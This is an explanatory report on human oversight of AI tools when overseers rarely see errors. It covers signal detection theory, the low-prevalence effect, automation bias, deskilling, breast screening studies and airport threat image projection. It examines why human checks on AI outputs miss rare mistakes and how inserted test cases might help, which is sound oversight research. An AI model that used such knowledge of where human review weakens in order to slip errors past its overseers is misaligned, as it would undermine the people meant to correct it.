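# Human oversight of AI when overseers rarely see the type of case

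## How rarity weakens a human check

Human oversight of AI means having a person check what an AI system produces or does, with the power to correct, refuse or stop it. Hospitals use it for software that reads scans, and software firms use it for AI programs that write and run code. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer can reduce either only if she notices when something is wrong, and people tend to be worse at noticing things they rarely see.

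Gaube and colleagues consider an AI tool that searches head CT scans for bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist or an emergency clinician then reviews the result. Suppose a city hospital and a small rural one both buy such a tool. At the city hospital, the reviewer is a brain-imaging specialist who sees a bleed every week. At the rural hospital, the reviewer is a generalist who sees about one a year. If the tool misses one bleed in twenty, the specialist will encounter two or three missed bleeds a year, and the generalist about one every twenty years. The two hospitals may therefore have very different protection against the same tool's errors.

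### Three kinds of rarity

Several things are rare for the rural generalist at once. She has little exposure to bleeds, meaning that she handles few cases of that type in a year. Most of the scans she checks are probably normal, so bleeds also have a low prevalence: they make up a small share of the stream. And the tool is usually right, so she has little experience of it failing. These conditions often come together, but any one of them can occur alone, as in three invented workplaces:

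| Workplace | Scans one overseer checks in a year | Scans with a bleed | Scans the AI gets wrong | What is rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island hospital | 8 | 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) | Exposure to bleeds |
| National reading centre | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) | Bleeds in the stream |
| Brain injury unit | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 2 (0.2%) | AI errors |

The island doctor sees four bleeds a year, too few to stay in practice, but half the scans contain one and the AI tool is wrong often enough to keep any doctor suspicious. The reader at the national centre sees two bleeds a week and knows what they look like, but has to find each one among about a hundred scans. In the brain injury unit, bleeds are routine and only the tool's errors are rare. The doctors on the island and in the unit each see two AI errors a year, but the tool is wrong on one in four of the island's scans and only one in five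 hundred of the unit's, so the unit's doctor has far more reason to stop looking for errors.

The remedies also differ. Practice on old scans would help the island doctor but would probably do little for the reader at the national centre, who already has the knowledge it would teach.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists analyse this kind of checking with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on unclear evidence. The observer says whether each item contains the thing sought, called the target. A "yes" is a hit if the target is present and a false alarm if it is absent. A "no" is a miss if the target is present and a correct rejection if it is absent. The hit rate, H, is the share of targets that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of items without a target to which she says "yes".

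*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains the model behind these rates. Each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, such as how much a pale patch on a scan looks like blood. Targets give more evidence on average than non-targets, but both groups vary, so their bell curves overlap. The observer picks a cut-off and says yes to anything above it.

Two quantities then describe her performance. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well she can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the curves. At c = 0 she favours neither answer; a positive c means that she demands more evidence before saying yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*,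 set out how to compute such measures from the observed rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the area under the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has d′ = 2 and c = 0. Another observer with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms also has d′ = 2, but her c is 1. She finds far fewer targets, although she can tell targets from non-targets equally well.

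Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to oversight, with the AI's mistakes as the targets instead of a disease. If the AI is seldom wrong, its overseer rarely sees a target, even where the disease is common.

In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers built an AI system that rates videos of teaching, planted errors among the ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each one. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. These rates give d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13 and c = 0.72, which indicate modest discriminability and a fairly strict cut-off. The value of c depends partly on the researchers' choice to count an agreement score of 2 or lower as a catch. The experts caught bigger errors more often, with 29% of ratings that were two points off caught and 55%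 of those that were four points off. If the false-alarm rate was 10% throughout, these correspond to a d′ of about 0.7 and 1.4.

### How much missing is rational

Where should a sensible observer put her cut-off? That depends on how common targets are and on what each mistake costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, observe that research on perception has mostly ignored varying payoffs while research on economic choice has mostly ignored unclear signals, although cancer detection involves both. Putting them together gives a rule for the best criterion:

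β = (odds against a target) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

c = ln(β) ÷ d′

Saying yes is better when the expected loss from a miss exceeds the expected loss from a false alarm. This happens when the evidence is more than β times as likely to appear with a target as with a non-target. For two bell curves of equal width, this likelihood ratio is e raised to the power d′x, where x is the evidence measured from the midpoint between the curves. Setting the ratio equal to β and taking logarithms gives the cut-off.

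Suppose an observer has d′ = 2, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. If half the items are targets, β is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the best criterion is the neutral point, and she misses 16% of targets. If only 1% of items are targets, the odds against a target are 99 to 1, so β is 99. Its logarithm is about 4.6, and dividing that by d′ gives a best criterion of 2.3, at which she misses about 90% of targets.

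| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best c | Targets missed | Non-targets reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.1 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 16% | 16% |

It seems perverse that the best observer should miss nine targets in ten. But consider 10,000 items with 100 targets among them. With the strict criterion she finds about 10 targets and raises about 5 false alarms, which makes 95 mistakes in all. With the neutral criterion she finds 84 targets and raises about 1,570 false alarms. If every mistake costs the same, the strict criterion is much better. (It is also barely better than having no observer: somebody who said no 10,000 times would make 100 mistakes.)

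The best criterion also depends on how much harm each type of error does. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, that ratio cancels the odds, so β returns to 1 and the neutral criterion is best again. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the neutral criterion now leads to about 3,100 units and the strict one to about 8,900.

A high miss rate is therefore weak evidence that an overseer is careless or incapable, because accepting some misses is rational when cases are rare. The fault is setting a cut-off that doesn't match the stakes, as when a clinician treats an overlooked bleed as no worse than an unnecessary second look. A hospital can't simply tell her to miss less. Moving her cut-off back to the neutral point means calling for a second look on 16% of normal scans, and someone has to decide that this is worth the expense.

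### A stricter criterion

Real observers raise their cut-off for reporting a target when targets become rare, so they miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The cut-off was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare than when about half the items contained one. Observers' ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices, so the specialist's weekly practice may not protect her. If bleeds are 1% of the cases she sees, her cut-off should become stricter too.

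The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that published results overstate an effect, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when observers learned after every item whether they had been right, presumably because this feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Many overseers get no such feedback, so their shift may be smaller than the one measured in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks in which people without feedback shifted the other way, broadening the rare category to include more items.

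Adding a second checker may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on labelling rare blood cells, points out that people who work on the same stream of cases all see few of the rare ones. They then tend to make errors on the same items, and a majority vote does not cancel those errors.

### Wandering attention

Watching for something that rarely happens is dull, and people miss more as the watch goes on. Researchers have known this since Mackworth's experiments, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. People whose attention drifts take in less of the evidence, so one would expect their sensitivity (d′) to fall, and many researchers have assumed that it does.

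Skinner and Giesbrecht object that most of the experiments cannot show whether people become less sensitive to targets or less willing to report them, because they record only the hit rate. Suppose an overseer starts with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 1, and so catches half the targets. An hour later she catches 31%. Her d′ may have halved to 1, which would raise her false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 6.7%, or her criterion may have tightened to 1.5, which would lower it to 0.6%. Only the false-alarm rate distinguishes the two explanations, and when people hardly ever raise false alarms there is almost nothing to compare. A hospital that records only what its overseers catch will likewise not know whether they need shorter shifts or a different idea of how serious a miss is.

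### Knowledge never gained, or since lost

The rural generalist may also not know what a small bleed looks like, and this problem would remain even if she were fully alert and had set her criterion perfectly. Low exposure should lower her d′. Suppose it is 1 where the specialist's is 2. To miss only 16% of bleeds, as the specialist does at the neutral point, she would have to raise the alarm on half of all normal scans.

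Years of monitoring an automated system may also turn an expert back into a beginner. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need more skill than average at that moment. But automation has removed the daily work through which they acquire and maintain skill. Physical skills fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge well only if they retrieve it often. They build that knowledge by acting and seeing the results, which classroom teaching does not replace.

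Bainbridge was particularly worried about the next generation of operators. Early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and their successors would lack that experience. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical, though she accepted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

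Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. They add that people who learn a job with an agent's help may never gain the skills needed to oversee the agent. This is a position paper, and the measurements of skill loss are more recent and less developed than the argument.

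### Reliance on the AI

People who work with a machine that is nearly always right come to rely on it. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, describes two errors that follow from it. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a tool marks a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed and the clinician starts treatment. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the tool misses a bleed and the clinician sends the patient home. Earlier reviews summarised in the paper found more misplaced trust where the machine was harder to check, and also where it was more accurate.

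Whether d′ (the overseer's ability to tell the tool's errors from its correct outputs) or the criterion changes depends on what the overseer does. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes people who follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach from people who know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A clinician who never opens the scan has a d′ near zero for the tool's errors, whatever her training, because she sees none of the evidence. If she sees a bleed the tool missed and still defers, she has kept her d′, but her criterion for overruling the tool is too strict.

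Some deference to the tool is sound, though. In the brain injury unit, the tool is wrong on one scan in 500, so the odds against an error are 499 to 1. If a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm, the best criterion for an overseer with d′ = 2 is about 3.1, and she lets 98% of the tool's errors through. That is a bias only if the harms are unequal. In medicine they usually are, so an overseer who trusts a good tool exactly as much as its record warrants can still trust it too much, given the harm a missed error could do to the patient.

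There is fairly broad evidence that automation bias occurs with modern AI. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find it in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and report that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Little research has followed users over years. Expertise gives some protection. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts were less inclined to follow wrong advice.

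In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. This matters for the two hospitals because the generalist may need more effort to settle a doubt about a scan. The specialist can look at the scan again, but the generalist may have to phone somebody who knows more, perhaps at night, even though the tool has found nothing.

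## Breast cancer screening: why rare findings are missed

About three or four of every 1,000 North American women who attend breast cancer screening have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) a year would therefore see 15 to 20 cancers, or about one for every 300 normal cases. Because radiologists know what cancer looks like but seldom see it in screening, screening is a good setting for studying how low prevalence affects checks by people with plenty of training and practice.

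### Known cancers in a clinic's daily work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, hid cases with known outcomes in the ordinary workload of a breast screening service at an urban hospital. Birdwell, the team's radiologist, chose 50 mammograms that showed a cancer and 50 from women who stayed cancer-free for at least two years afterwards. Some of the cancers were hard to find. They were visible in hindsight on mammograms taken a year or two before diagnosis, but the original reader had passed those mammograms as normal.

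The researchers gave the cases invented names and added them to the reading queue over nine months. Fourteen radiologists, with 5 to 30 years of experience, each read seven or eight of them among real patients' images. None reported noticing that a case was out of place, although a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on one learned then that it was a test. Because the cases were added slowly, cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1% of the cases in the queue. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. Half of the cases now contained a cancer, and the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment.

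In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In the session, they missed 12% of the same cancers. The d′ and c in this table follow from those rates by the usual formulas:

| Setting | Prevalence | Cancers missed | Normal cases reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Later session | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

Radiologists could see the 15 cancers that the clinic missed. In a later session, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

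The criterion was stricter in the clinic, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, but d′ was also lower. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms should have fallen from 27% of normal cases to about 10%. They fell only to 20%, and that drop was not statistically significant. The lower d′ could be due to chance, because one radiologist read each case once in the clinic, and 50 cancers and 50 normal cases are only enough to estimate d′ to within about 0.3 either way. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that misses rose, but weaker evidence about why.

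Whether the clinic's readers were too strict depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to call back a healthy woman. Cancer is present in 0.3% of real cases, so the odds against it are about 330 to 1. At those odds, by the formula for the best criterion, the clinic's cut-off is right for someone who thinks a miss is about 270 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. In the later session the odds were even, and the cut-off was right for someone who thinks a miss is 1.7 times as bad, though the readers may have cared about different things there because no patient's health depended on the session. The readers were stricter when cancers were rare, but by much less than a person with fixed values would have been. Evans and colleagues suspect that a caution about rare things that helps people in ordinary life does harm in screening. On these figures, they are right if a missed cancer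 does more harm than about 270 unnecessary recalls.

### A clinic compared with a laboratory

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, and Evans and colleagues say that the ideal experiment is impossible. Radiologists in a clinic would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms. The researchers also could not choose who read which case in the clinic, so they treated the whole practice as one observer. When they counted only the clinic cases that the six later readers had handled, 41% of the total, the pattern was the same but statistically weaker.

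A rival account would have to explain why radiologists miss more when they believe they are doing their real job. Motivation seems unlikely to be the reason, since they should try harder when they think the patients are real.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory that they had originally read in the clinic, and they performed better overall in the clinic. That suggests that a laboratory does not in itself make readers sharper, so the setting is unlikely to explain why misses fell from 30% to 12% in the study by Evans and colleagues. But cancer was also more common in the 2008 laboratory set than in the clinic, and the readers still did worse in the laboratory. This result combined sensitivity and specificity, so it doesn't flatly contradict a finding about misses, but it is still a reason not to assume that the effect is the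 same size in every clinic.

### The share of targets and the number of targets

Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had already measured the effect in the laboratory in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for a target in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

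People who search at 1% prevalence see few targets, so they also get less practice at recognising them. To tell whether low prevalence or lack of practice mattered, Wolfe and his colleagues compared misses over similar numbers of targets at 1% and 50% prevalence. Volunteers still missed more at 1%, so the misses depended on how thinly the targets were spread, and the small number of targets could not by itself explain them. This is the closest the laboratory work comes to separating prevalence from exposure. However, it equalised practice only within an experiment, and the volunteers hardly needed practice to know what they were looking for.

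### Rare signs of a common disease

Breast cancer can appear on a mammogram in several ways, and some are far rarer than the cancer itself. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) give the example of architectural distortion, a disturbance in the breast tissue's pattern that can indicate cancer. It appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see two or three cases at most.

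No laboratory could run enough trials to study targets this rare, so Mitroff and Biggs used data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-rays of hand luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the data covered about 200 million trials and 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those from the 30 kinds that each appeared in less than 0.15% of trials.

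Detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and this curve accounted for about 92% of the variation between items. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers detection by the same number of percentage points. A drop from 1% to 0.1% therefore lowers detection as much as a drop from 10% to 1%, even though it removes far fewer items from the stream.

This means an overseer can be experienced with a category of case and still rarely see some types within it. The city specialist sees a bleed every week, but if one kind makes up 2% of bleeds, she sees that kind about once a year, as often as the rural generalist sees any bleed. A hospital that counts only total bleeds will record her as experienced with the rare kind too.

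One weakness of the game as evidence is that Mitroff and Biggs did not test professional screeners, as Smithsonian magazine pointed out. Wolfe's control separated the effect of low prevalence from that of lack of practice, but the game does not, because players had little practice with the items they rarely saw. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

### Feedback and knowledge of the odds

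In a leading psychological model of the extra misses, which Caruso and colleagues describe in their meta-analysis, the observer has two thresholds. One is how much evidence she needs before she calls an item a target, and the other is how long she searches before she answers no. When targets are rare, she may require more evidence, stop looking sooner, or both.

The pooled results support a shift in the evidence that people demand. The shift was larger when the two prevalences were further apart, so people seem to respond to how rare a target is, not just to whether it is rare. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, but this is measured against the spread among observers, so it is not comparable with the 0.44 difference in c in the mammography experiment. The studies varied so much that Caruso and colleagues expect a new one to find a shift anywhere between 0.1 and 3.5 standard deviations,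 which is from almost nothing to a very large effect. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, the range in which cancer screening takes place.

Feedback after every item made the shift larger. Radiologists in a clinic do not learn after each mammogram whether they were right, so it is unclear why they would show the effect.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked experts and novices whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Blasts made up half of the images at first and then a fifth, but nobody told the observers this. With feedback after each image, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts became rare, though the experts less so. Without feedback, neither group changed much. Lyu and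 colleagues reason that feedback works by revealing the odds, so people who already know the odds can become stricter without it. In earlier work by Trueblood and others, observers who learned the prevalence at the start of each block did become stricter without feedback. Mammographers know that cancer is rare, so they may do the same.

Telling a person who checks an AI tool that the tool is right 99.5% of the time may have the same effect as months of uneventful checking. None of these experiments tested this, but the mechanism would be the same.

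In the blood-cell experiment, some of the novices did the feedback part first and became strict during it. They stayed strict for all 120 images of the next part, even though half of those images showed blasts. That part gave no feedback, so they had no way of noticing that targets had become common. This is rather worrying, because an overseer used to a reliable AI tool might be just as slow to adjust if an update made the tool worse.

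### Wandering minds

People might also miss rare targets because they are bored and thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested this in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) with 60 volunteers, who looked for a letter T among letter Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 of the volunteers and in half for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or about something else. It did not tell people whether their answers were right, so that they would not blame an error on a wandering mind.

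People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the low-prevalence group reported more wandering on displays that contained a target. In several of the statistical models, prevalence did not improve the predictions once wandering was included. This surprised the researchers, who had expected wandering to explain only part of the effect of prevalence. They concluded, more cautiously, that wandering explains much of the effect and that prevalence also acts directly. They suspect that their questions kept people more alert than usual, in which case the experiment understates the role of wandering.

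Even the cautious conclusion looks a little strong. Mind wandering raised false alarms as well as misses, which points to a loss of d′, but the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled showed no reliable loss of d′ when targets were rare. Mind wandering also made people slower to answer no, while low prevalence made them quicker. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often their minds wandered on displays without a target, which were 90% of what the low-prevalence group saw. Researchers can't assign people to mind-wander, so something else, such as fatigue, may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

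Mind-wandering probably adds to the misses in a dull job. But when findings are rare, even a perfectly attentive overseer has reason to require stronger evidence before flagging a case, and a hospital that only tried to keep its readers alert would not address that cause of misses.

### Looking everywhere and still missing

If people miss rare targets because they give up too soon, making sure they look at everything should help. Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026), in *No stone unturned*, found a task in which people looked at nearly everything anyway. Volunteers used a mouse to turn virtual cubes on a screen and check whether any face carried a T. One experiment had 53 people and four cubes per trial, and another had 50 people and eight cubes per trial. A T was present in either 10% or 50% of trials.

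In both experiments, people missed more targets when targets were rare. But on trials without a target, prevalence didn't affect how long they searched or how fast they turned the cubes, and they uncovered about 95% of the faces whether targets were rare or common. In the low-prevalence groups, about 92% of misses happened although the T had been in view, so people either didn't recognise it or didn't accept it as the target. The researchers think a stricter criterion is the likely reason. They add that handling objects may use up some of the attention that recognition needs, since people in the high-prevalence groups also overlooked many targets that were in view.

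The rise in misses was smaller than in most visual search experiments, perhaps because there was no feedback. The researchers also expect people to search less thoroughly in a messier, more realistic setting, but early stopping cannot explain the misses in this study.

*An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* draws on two experiments in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The experimenters told them beforehand to expect different numbers of abnormal films. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal film when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22. The extra time may have done little to improve their accuracy. *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, by Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, summarises earlier eye-tracking studies of chest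 films as finding more scrutiny but no difference in accuracy.

So time spent is a poor measure of how well somebody has checked. A hospital could log how long each reader keeps a scan open and whether she scrolls through every slice, but in the cube experiments, such a log would have looked the same for the people who missed more targets as for those who missed fewer.

### Experiments in which rare targets were not missed more

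Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many laboratory misses are slips of the finger. When nearly every answer is no, people get into a rhythm and press "no" before they can stop themselves. The researchers repeated Wolfe's kind of search with 20 young adults and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, after corrections |
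|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When volunteers had a key to correct their answers, misses no longer rose significantly as targets became rarer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Slips of this kind are also unlikely to cause missed cancers. Fleck and Mitroff report that their volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They concluded that radiology might have no prevalence problem, and cited a 2003 laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on the accuracy of image readers. That study measured overall accuracy, which can stay the same while the balance between misses and false alarms changes, as Evans and colleagues note. The argument about slips applies better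 to quick, repetitive approvals, where an undo button may be a useful protection that is easy to add.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct contrary evidence on medical images. Ten radiologists and ten novices searched 2,000 lung CT images for three kinds of lesion. Bullae, air pockets that usually don't matter, appeared in 40% of the images. Ground-glass nodules, which can be early cancer, appeared in 8%, and cancers in 2%.

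| Observers | Bullae missed (40%) | Nodules missed (8%) | Cancers missed (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| Radiologists | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The novices' miss rates did not differ significantly between the lesions, but with only ten people, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The radiologists missed the rare lesions less often than the common one.

Nakashima and colleagues give two main reasons. First, their observers had to name the lesion, and choosing among several answers may have kept them from answering "absent" automatically. Second, the radiologists knew which lesions were dangerous. Instructions alone may not supply that knowledge, since novices in an earlier experiment kept missing rare targets even after hearing that finding them was very important. The task was also fairly easy, because the lesions differed in brightness and stood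 out from the surrounding blood vessels.

Unlike in a screening clinic, where findings of any kind are rare, half of the images in the experiment contained some lesion. The observers therefore had no reason to expect to find nothing, even though cancers were rare. The results are encouraging about detecting rare but serious findings in a mixed workload, but they are weaker evidence about workloads in which almost every image is normal.

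Less experienced people may err in the opposite direction. In *Hip fracture or not?*, an experiment on medical practitioners, experts became stricter about reporting a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more likely to report one. If the rural generalist resembles those novices, rarity might lead her to see bleeds that aren't there, and her hospital would need to guard against unnecessary transfers as well as missed bleeds.

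### Exposure over a year

The targets in these experiments were tumours, tools, letters and abnormal cells, not mistakes made by AI systems, though the mammograms carried marks from an older kind of detection software. Applying the results to AI oversight assumes that people treat a rare machine error much as they treat a rare object.

A larger gap is that none of these researchers varied exposure, the number of cases of a type that a person handles in a year. The six radiologists who read the mammograms under both conditions had the same years of practice in each, and only the mix of cases changed. Comparisons of experts with novices come closer, but those groups also differ in training and much else. Isolating exposure would require giving equally trained clinicians different caseloads, such as five bleeds a year for some and a hundred for others, and then testing them all at the same prevalence.

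Without such an experiment, it would be a mistake to estimate the rural generalist's miss rate from a curve like the one from the airport game. Half of the few scans she reads contain a bleed, so the low-prevalence effect should barely affect her, but she may still miss bleeds because she has forgotten what a small one looks like.

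## Airport baggage screening: inserting known test cases

Psychologists have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review several. Showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at made no difference, and forcing them to wait before answering did not remove the effect. Asking them to pick the item that looked most like the target removed it, but this means they flag something in every picture. When other researchers then asked people whether the item they picked was a target, the effect came back.

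Another approach is to make targets less rare. Many airports add fictional weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection (TIP). Each fictional weapon is an inserted test case, an item with a known answer that appears in the normal workflow. Similarly, a hospital could occasionally give the person reviewing an AI tool's answers a scan that the hospital knows the tool got wrong.

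### How threat image projection works

The software has a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. Every so often it picks one, chooses a position and an angle, and blends it into the image of a bag passing through the machine. It adjusts the weapon's colour and brightness to allow for whatever else lies in that part of the bag. The screener sees only the combined image and decides whether it shows a threat. If she reports the weapon, she immediately sees a message that it was a test. The software also records whether she found it, and over time these records give her hit rate.

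TIP could improve security by making threats seem more common, giving screeners feedback and practice, and showing the airport which screeners need help. The evidence for each is different.

### Rules and field evidence

*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) set out how American researchers planned to test threat image projection (TIP) on a machine that detects explosives. Many countries now require TIP, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports that follow EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. The UK controls which test images its airports use, and the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016) lists the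 approved library.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs airport screening in the United States. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the federal audit office, GAO, TSA policy requires airport managers to check TIP results every month and send screeners for retraining if they find less than a target share of the fictional weapons. The target is secret.

There is little public evidence that TIP helps screeners find real threats, and American performance data are secret. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. They give no figure for the increase, and airports that adopt a new system may differ from others in training or equipment.

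Some airports received new X-ray machines between 2009 and 2012, and software problems forced the TSA to switch TIP off on those machines for an extended period. In principle, the TSA could have used this period as an experiment, comparing how many hidden weapons screeners found with and without TIP in covert tests, in which people carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. But those tests were unreliable too. When a contractor repeated them at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than in the tests that local staff had run. TSA officials suspected that local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports told GAO that they struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

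### Making threats seem less rare

The best evidence on apparent prevalence comes from the laboratory. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among letter Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays, and students received no feedback on these. In another block of trials, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these all at once, with a T in half of them. Others saw them scattered through the block, with a T in every one, which raised the overall share with a T from 10% to 25%. Both groups found more of the real targets when they had the extra displays, and neither arrangement was clearly better.

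The second experiment tested whether practice on one target helps with another. The 160 participants looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the real displays. The researchers added 50 test displays to 150 real ones and varied how many of the tests showed each letter. In the table, the increase in the hit rate is measured in standard deviations of the participants' individual changes.

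| Share of tests showing this letter | Letter's share of all displays | Increase in hit rate for real targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | None (−0.16, not significant) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

People got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the tests. Adding tests of the other letter made the untested letter slightly rarer, reducing it from 10% to 7.5% of the displays.

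Becker and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of 32 people. With tests in the stream, these people found 76% of the real targets, up from 68% without tests. Their eyes went first to items that resembled the letter they had often seen in tests, so they failed to look at the target on 12.5% of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8%. They did not look at more items before giving up. A screener who has just seen several fictional guns may likewise look first at anything gun-shaped, which would help her find guns but not necessarily bombs.

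False alarms stayed below 2.2% in the first experiment and did not rise in any of the four. This is encouraging, but Ts and Ls are easy to tell apart once you look at them, and false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or the criterion. The tests also made up between a sixth and a quarter of everything people saw, which is more than most workplaces could include.

### Feedback, true and false

To find out whether feedback matters, Becker and colleagues ran a fourth experiment in which 38 people received no feedback on the tests and 43 did. Tests helped both groups find the letter that appeared in most of the tests, by about eight percentage points overall. Only the group with feedback also improved on the letter that the tests seldom showed. But the people in that group may have been better searchers, which weakens the evidence for feedback. They found more targets overall, 75% against 68%,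 and their lead was not reliably larger in the block with tests than in the block without them. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because a missed test can't make targets seem more common unless the searcher learns that she missed it.

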